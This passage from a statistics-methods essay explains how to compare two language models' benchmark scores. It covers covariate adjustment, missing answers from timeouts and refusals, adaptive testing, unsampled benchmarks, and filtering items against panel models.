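Huang treats the 7.1% as a warning sign and says the adjusted intervals are not guaranteed to be valid. According to Huang, a stronger guarantee would require fixing the adjustment in advance and either knowing the covariate mean or estimating it independently. Without the second condition, the adjustment can't make the comparison more precise. Huang also recommends reporting the raw interval alongside the adjusted one, and the raw interval is the one to rely on.

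### Choosing among many covariates

Huang's other main finding concerns how well covariates predict runs that weren't used to choose them, so it doesn't depend on the standard error. The logs contained between 672 and 1,719 candidate statistics for each combination of model and dataset. Huang sorted these into five families, such as training loss and gradient size, which gave 45 combinations of model, dataset and family. For each one, Huang chose the statistic most correlated with final accuracy in about 40 runs and applied it to the remaining 10. This increased the variance in 39 of the 45 cases. When Huang chose the statistic using all 50 runs, it appeared to reduce the variance in 44 cases.

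The cause is chance correlation. With 40 runs, the best of 1,000 independent covariates unrelated to the outcome will typically appear to explain about a quarter of the variance. With 400 items, it will appear to explain about 3%, as much as the difficulty label really explains in the running example. Early loss, which Huang picked beforehand because other research had linked it to final results, never increased the variance by more than 5.8%, while searching all the statistics increased it by up to 41%.

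When both models answer every item, searching for a covariate can distort only the standard error. In a split design, or with a larger pool, each covariate gives a slightly different lead, so an analyst who tries many can end up with whichever lead looks best. The evaluator should therefore name the covariate, its coding and the form of the regression before seeing either model's scores. The evaluator can still search earlier models' results for the item property that best predicts differences between models, and then fix that choice for the new comparison.

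## Is difficulty still a valid covariate when items were not assigned or chosen at random?

When both models answer every item, difficulty cannot bias the comparison on those items, so the evaluator doesn't need random assignment. A's lead on the benchmark would still be the average of D even if someone filled it with hard questions or labeled half of them wrongly.

This protection no longer applies when the models have scores on different items, because one timed out or refused, or because the published results are incomplete. It also doesn't apply when the evaluator wants to make a claim about items beyond the benchmark, but the benchmark is not a random sample of them.

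### Scores on different items

Suppose a leaderboard has A's scores on 70% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, and B's scores on the rest, so each model has 200 scores. If both keep their usual success rates, A averages 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81.0% and B averages 0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 42 = 55.8%. A appears to lead by 25.2 points, though its true lead over the 400 items is 10 points.

Adjusting for difficulty corrects this. Model A leads by 2 points on the easy items and by 18 on the hard ones, and the Lin estimator averages the two to get 10. The adjustment removes a bias of 15.2 points here, whereas in a random split it would only remove noise from an estimate that is already right on average. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how good the adjustment is.

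Adjusting for difficulty here requires the same assumptions as comparing treatments that patients chose for themselves. First, no unmeasured factor can affect both assignment and score, so that among items with equal covariate values, which model answered is unrelated to how well either would do. Second, both models must have answered some items at every level of the covariate (overlap). If A had answered only easy items, the data would contain no scores for A on hard ones. Third, the analyst needs a correct statistical model of how either scores or assignment depends on the covariate. Some estimators use both and need only one to be correct. With two difficulty categories, separate slopes for the two AI models can fit any pattern, so the example meets this third condition automatically. With a continuous measure of difficulty, a straight line that fits badly can bias the result, though it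 would not if a large set of items had been split at random.

The labels must also be accurate. If some are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the models and their scores, the adjusted lead becomes:

| Share of labels that are wrong | A's adjusted lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 13.3 points |
| 10% | 16.1 points |
| 20% | 20.3 points |
| 50% (label carries no information) | 25.2 points |

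With 20% of the difficulty labels wrong, 90% of the items labelled "easy" that A answered are actually easy, compared with only 63% of those B answered, so comparing the models within that label still favours A. If the items had been split at random, wrong labels would affect both models' items alike and only reduce precision.

The robust standard error is 4.5 or 4.6 points in every row of the table, so it does not reflect the bias. With 20% of the labels wrong, the 95% interval runs from 11.4 to 29.3 points and excludes the true lead. A benchmark 100 times as large would narrow the interval to between 19.4 and 21.2 points, but it would still be centered on the wrong value.

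Errors of this size are realistic. NIST estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 models and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The three groups of questions it plotted, from "undergraduate" to "expert", had almost the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

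Adjusting for difficulty may not be enough even when difficulty is measured perfectly, because some models do better on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, which analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two models had total scores only 14 items apart, but when the researchers removed the estimated effect of these tendencies, the models' ranks moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. If two such models had answered different items, the share of "Yes" items in each set would also affect the comparison, and adjusting for difficulty would not correct for it.

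One cautious way to handle separate item sets is to stratify by difficulty and treat the results as descriptive. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* does this because models averaged 62% on its English questions and 48% on its questions in Indian languages, which came from a different source. The paper says that isolating the effect of language would take a matched, translated benchmark. With four models, its difficulty score for each target model can take only four values, so items in the same group may still differ a good deal in difficulty.

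### Timeouts, refusals and ungraded answers

Missing scores create the same problem on a smaller scale. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates the three standard patterns of missing data. Scores are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the items or models, as with a brief network fault. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded information, such as the subject. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on what the missing score would have been. Adjusting for recorded covariates can correct the second pattern but not the third.

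Suppose B answers all 400 items and A leaves 40 of the hard ones unanswered. In one case, those 40 are typical hard items. In the other, they are items A would have got wrong, and B gets 10 of them right. If A had answered every item, it would lead B by 10 points in both cases.

| Treatment of the 40 items | Typical hard items | Items A would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only the 360 items both answered | 9.1 points | 13.9 points |
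| The same, adjusted to half hard items | 10.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Count A's missing answers as wrong | 4.0 points | 10.0 points |

The adjustment is exactly right in the first column but makes the estimate worse in the second. The evaluator can't prove from the scores on the 360 items which column applies, but can always report a range. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives the smallest lead A could have had by answering everything, and counting them as right gives the largest. The range is 4 to 14 points in the first column and 10 to 20 in the second, and both ranges contain the true lead, whatever the reason the answers are missing. The range is as wide as the share of answers missing, so it's useful only when that share is small.

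How we handle failures to answer also changes what the comparison estimates. If we keep only the items that both models answered, the result describes only those items, and which items remain depends partly on the models. Counting failures as wrong instead compares the systems as they ran, including their time limits and safeguards.

Refusals illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that automated classifiers, which produce many false positives, block biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and pass them to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers, so its score describes the two models together. Another tester, Vals AI, published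 two sets of scores, one with the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

A buyer who will meet the same refusals should want one of those scores, but neither reveals much about what Fable 5 itself can do in biology. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so there is no overlap, and adjusting for subject would mean guessing at scores nobody has observed. Refusal rates also depend on the software around the model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on one benchmark the successor model refused 49.3% of the time in one harness (the program that gives a model its tools) and 16.8% in another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to read transcripts for subtle refusals.

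Voluntary abstentions raise a milder form of the same question. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which penalizes wrong answers, is slightly lower. If abstentions counted as wrong, Mythos 5.1 would score higher than Mythos 5.

Counting timeouts as wrong is correct if the claim is about solving tasks within the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, were timeouts. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT 5.4 and cut the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. The harnesses did perform differently under the original limit, but mostly because one was faster than the other.

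Faults in the test infrastructure are different, because they give no information about the model. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, scores timeouts and memory overruns as the agent's failures but reruns anything an outage interrupted. *Group of Skills* (2026) also counts timeouts as failures, but generally excludes runs lost to infrastructure faults. Rerunning is better for comparing two models, because it gives both a score on every item.

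*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a wrong classification can distort a comparison. A public leaderboard compared two scaffolds, programs that turn a language model into an agent, on customer-service tasks for an airline. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. It graded 98% of one scaffold's conversations but 51% of the other's, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded ones as failures. Over nine models and 41 tasks, the second scaffold trailed by 13 percentage points. Liu graded the ungraded conversations from their saved records, which raised that scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and left the two scaffolds tied.

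Part of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but accuracy still rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change. Comparing only graded conversations would not have been safe, because how an agent ended a conversation determined whether it was graded. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the fraction of attempts they graded, which would have exposed this error immediately.

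Published results often lack a model's scores for entire benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) considers it unlikely that these scores are missing at random, because a model's age, provider and popularity affect which tests people run on it. Restricting the comparison to shared items requires results for individual questions, which may not be available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used average scores because many benchmarks had no question-level results available.

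### Tests that adapt to the model

In adaptive testing, the evaluator deliberately gives each model different items. A program estimates the model's ability after each answer and chooses the next item to be as informative as possible. A common version describes the chance of a right answer by

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The information in an answer is a² × P × (1 − P), which is largest when b equals θ and the model has a 50% chance. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes the consequence that weaker models get easier items and stronger models get harder ones.

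Two models that take an adaptive test will each get roughly half their items right, so the raw difference in scores is almost no evidence of which is better. The comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. The assumption that item selection depends only on recorded data is easier to defend here than with missing data, because the program selects items using only recorded answers and item properties. The other assumptions are harder to defend, because overlap is poor by design and the result depends on the formula for P and on the recorded difficulties.

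If the recorded difficulties of A's items are all 0.2 too high while B's are correct, A's estimated ability will also be 0.2 too high. With a discrimination of a = 1, this adds about 5 percentage points to A's predicted accuracy on an item it gets right half the time. A standard error that treats the difficulties as known does not account for this error. If both models had answered the same items, the error would have raised both estimates and largely cancelled in the comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab lists outdated difficulty estimates among the open problems of AI measurement.

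Adaptive testing saves items. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) simulated tests drawn from a bank of 2,815 medical questions. With 50 items, the typical error in estimated ability was 0.398 for adaptive selection and 0.506 for random selection. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, random selection would need about 81 items to match adaptive selection. The Stanford textbook cites a much larger saving, in which 50 adaptively chosen questions supported decisions as accurate as thousands of ordinary ones. Part of any such saving comes from using a small sample, so random selection of the same size is the fairer benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* cites studies in which random sampling was competitive and methods for shrinking benchmarks were sensitive to the calibration data and to changes in the models.

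*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that models are harder to compare directly when they answer different sequences of items, and that an adaptive subset may no longer represent the full benchmark without a suitable correction. The selection method of Wu, Nair and Candès corrects for this by weighting each answer according to its item's chance of selection, which requires every item to have some chance of being selected. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) draws each item at random from the five most informative candidates, so every other item has no chance at that step and weighting cannot recover the benchmark's average.

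For comparing two models, a shared subset is simpler than adaptive selection. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this approach, which fixes one informative subset in advance for all models. The paired difference on that subset needs no adjustment, but it is still not the difference on the full benchmark. In the running example, A's lead would be close to 18 points on a subset made up mostly of hard items.

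### A benchmark that nobody sampled

The item-population target requires the benchmark to be a random sample of items, but few benchmarks are. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Random sampling was used at least partly in 17.1% of them and was the only method in 7.0%. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling (using whatever data were at hand), and 27.0% relied on it partly.

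A serious objection to the paired standard error is that it measures the chance variation from drawing items at random from a population, when no such draw took place and no one has defined the population. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists independent draws, or at least a representative sample, among the conditions for reading a benchmark score as performance on a task. Bai and colleagues note that researchers often prefer to treat the set of units as fixed when it is hard to say what population the units could be a sample from.

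Treating the items as a sample is defensible because few readers care only about the fixed set, and Bean and colleagues themselves describe a benchmark's items as in effect a sample from a larger conceptual set. Intervals for a larger population are also usually wide enough for the fixed set, so an evaluator who assumes sampling errs on the side of caution for claims about the fixed set alone.

Both positions can be right if the evaluator specifies the population. The most defensible choice is the set of items that the same developers might have produced by the same process. For that population, 2.40 points is a reasonable measure of how far luck could have moved A's lead. It doesn't account for differences between the items this process produces and actual use, and adding more items of the same kind won't reduce those differences. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics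 competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to handle, so they don't test how well a model handles large ones. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* recommends only that researchers choose their target deliberately, and notes that the pools used for prediction-powered inference are often convenience samples too.

If the evaluator knows how the benchmark differs from actual use, a third option is to reweight the benchmark. Suppose 80% of the tasks in an application are hard. A's expected lead there is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 18 = 14.8 points.

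| Claim | A's lead | Standard error | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 400 items, deterministic answers | 10.0 points | 0 | Nothing further |
| New items from the same process | 10.0 points | 2.4 points | The items resemble random draws from that process |
| An application with 80% hard items | 14.8 points | 3.4 points | Within each difficulty level, the items resemble those in the application |

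The standard error rises to 3.4 points because the estimate now gives more weight to the 200 hard items, where D varies more. A regression of D on difficulty gives the same result if the analyst centres the label on 0.8 instead of the benchmark's average. The ordinary robust standard error is then correct without the slope-difference term, because the 80% is a stated constant, not an estimate.

Accurate labels matter here too, even though both models answered every item. If 20% of the labels were wrong, giving the items labelled "hard" a weight of 80% would put A's lead at 12.9 points. Stating the mix also shows how much a conclusion depends on it. A leads at both levels of difficulty, so no mix would put B ahead. In the earlier example with diagrams, A led by 30 points on items with a diagram and trailed by 10 on the rest, so B would be ahead in any application where fewer than a quarter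 of the items have a diagram.

Reweighting cannot reach items that the developers excluded. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a way to judge how much that could matter. If a rule excludes a share W of the items, then

lead on all items = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on excluded items

The models' order on the full set of items reverses if A's lead drops from the kept to the excluded items by more than its lead on the kept items divided by W, the share of items excluded. With a 10-point lead and 60% of the items excluded, that threshold is 16.7 points, so A would have to trail by more than 6.7 points on the excluded items. Calculating the threshold requires no new answers, but checking whether the drop exceeds it requires the models' answers on the excluded items.

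Li audited ten benchmarks for tasks such as search and recommendation, and seven of them excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. For one benchmark, which tests the prediction of links between word meanings, Li recovered the excluded words and compared six models on them. One of the 15 pairs of models changed order on the main measure. That reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded words to be as common as the kept ones, and it didn't occur on a second measure of accuracy. A single reversal is weak evidence because the intervals don't allow for 15 comparisons, but the case shows a ranking that depends on the mix of rare and common items.

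### Items kept because a model failed them

Selection does the most harm when it uses the scores of one of the models being compared. Suppose a developer wants a harder test and keeps only the 100 items that model A got wrong. A led by 10 points on the full test, but on these items A scores 0% and B scores 28%, with a paired standard error of only 4.5 points for the difference. If the developer had instead kept the items that B got wrong, A would lead by 49 points.

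Adjusting for difficulty doesn't help when the items were selected because A failed them. A failed 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, and B got 8 of the easy items and 20 of the hard ones right. A therefore trails by 40 percentage points on the easy items and 25 on the hard ones, or by 32.5 if the two levels get equal weight. Difficulty only partly predicts A's score, so adjusting for it can't undo selection on the score itself. If A answered the 100 items again, it would get some right by chance and the deficit would shrink, but any item that A reliably fails would still be in the set.

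Real filters are milder because they use a panel of models. MMLU-Pro, for instance, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li proved that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score on the surviving items, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. The vote matters only for items that one more correct answer would remove, and such an item survives only if the member gets it wrong.

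Suppose a panel with another model in A's place keeps 150 items, and A solves 60 of them, or 40%. Putting A on the panel adds four items that A fails and removes four that it solves, so A now solves 56 of 150, or 37.3%. Using archived results and random panels of eight, Li found that this penalty averaged 4.07 points on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU, the benchmark from which MMLU-Pro was developed. It fell to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 panel members and to 1.03 on MMLU with 64.

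The penalty shrank to about a third of its size when Li scored BigCodeBench panel members on fresh answers to a reworded version of each task. Related models were also affected. When four of the eight panel members came from one line of models, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than with a more varied panel, relative to similar models from unaffected lines.

On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, five of its eight filter models scored 1.68 points lower on average than comparable models that were not used for filtering. The difference ranged from 5.36 points lower for Llama-2-13b to about a point higher for Yi-6B. The developers also removed questions in a later review, so Li cannot attribute the whole difference to filtering by the eight models.

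Whether filtering the questions reorders models depends on which models are compared. Among 35 filter models and unrelated systems that scored clearly above guessing, 7 of 595 pairs changed order between the full and the filtered questions, no more than random subsets of the same size would produce. When Li added models descended from the filter models, 36 reversals were statistically clear. In all 36, the model that lost its lead descended from one of two Llama-2 models, whose family had four of the eight votes.

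Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had earlier found larger disruptions in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, where they filtered four language tests against each of 18 models. Stronger filters produced harder tests but unstable rankings, and a model built on the same base as the filter did much worse. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after the strongest filter was applied. The paper acknowledges that scores this close together can easily change order by chance. The filter also favoured items whose answers people disagreed about, so some of the added difficulty may have come from disputes over the right answer.

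A simple comparison of average scores can miss this kind of bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked whether the model families used to build it had gained an advantage. Those families scored higher than three others, which the paper attributes to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. That explanation is plausible, but differences in strength this large could also hide a penalty for having been used to build the test. Li's method avoids the problem by changing one panel member at a time and scoring the same model before and after.

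An evaluator who suspects such a filter can run both models on a random sample of the removed items, then average the results for removed and kept items, weighted by their true shares. In the example, A solves all 300 removed items and B solves 232, so A leads by 22.7 points. Weighting that lead by three quarters and A's 28-point deficit on the kept items by one quarter gives the original 10-point lead.
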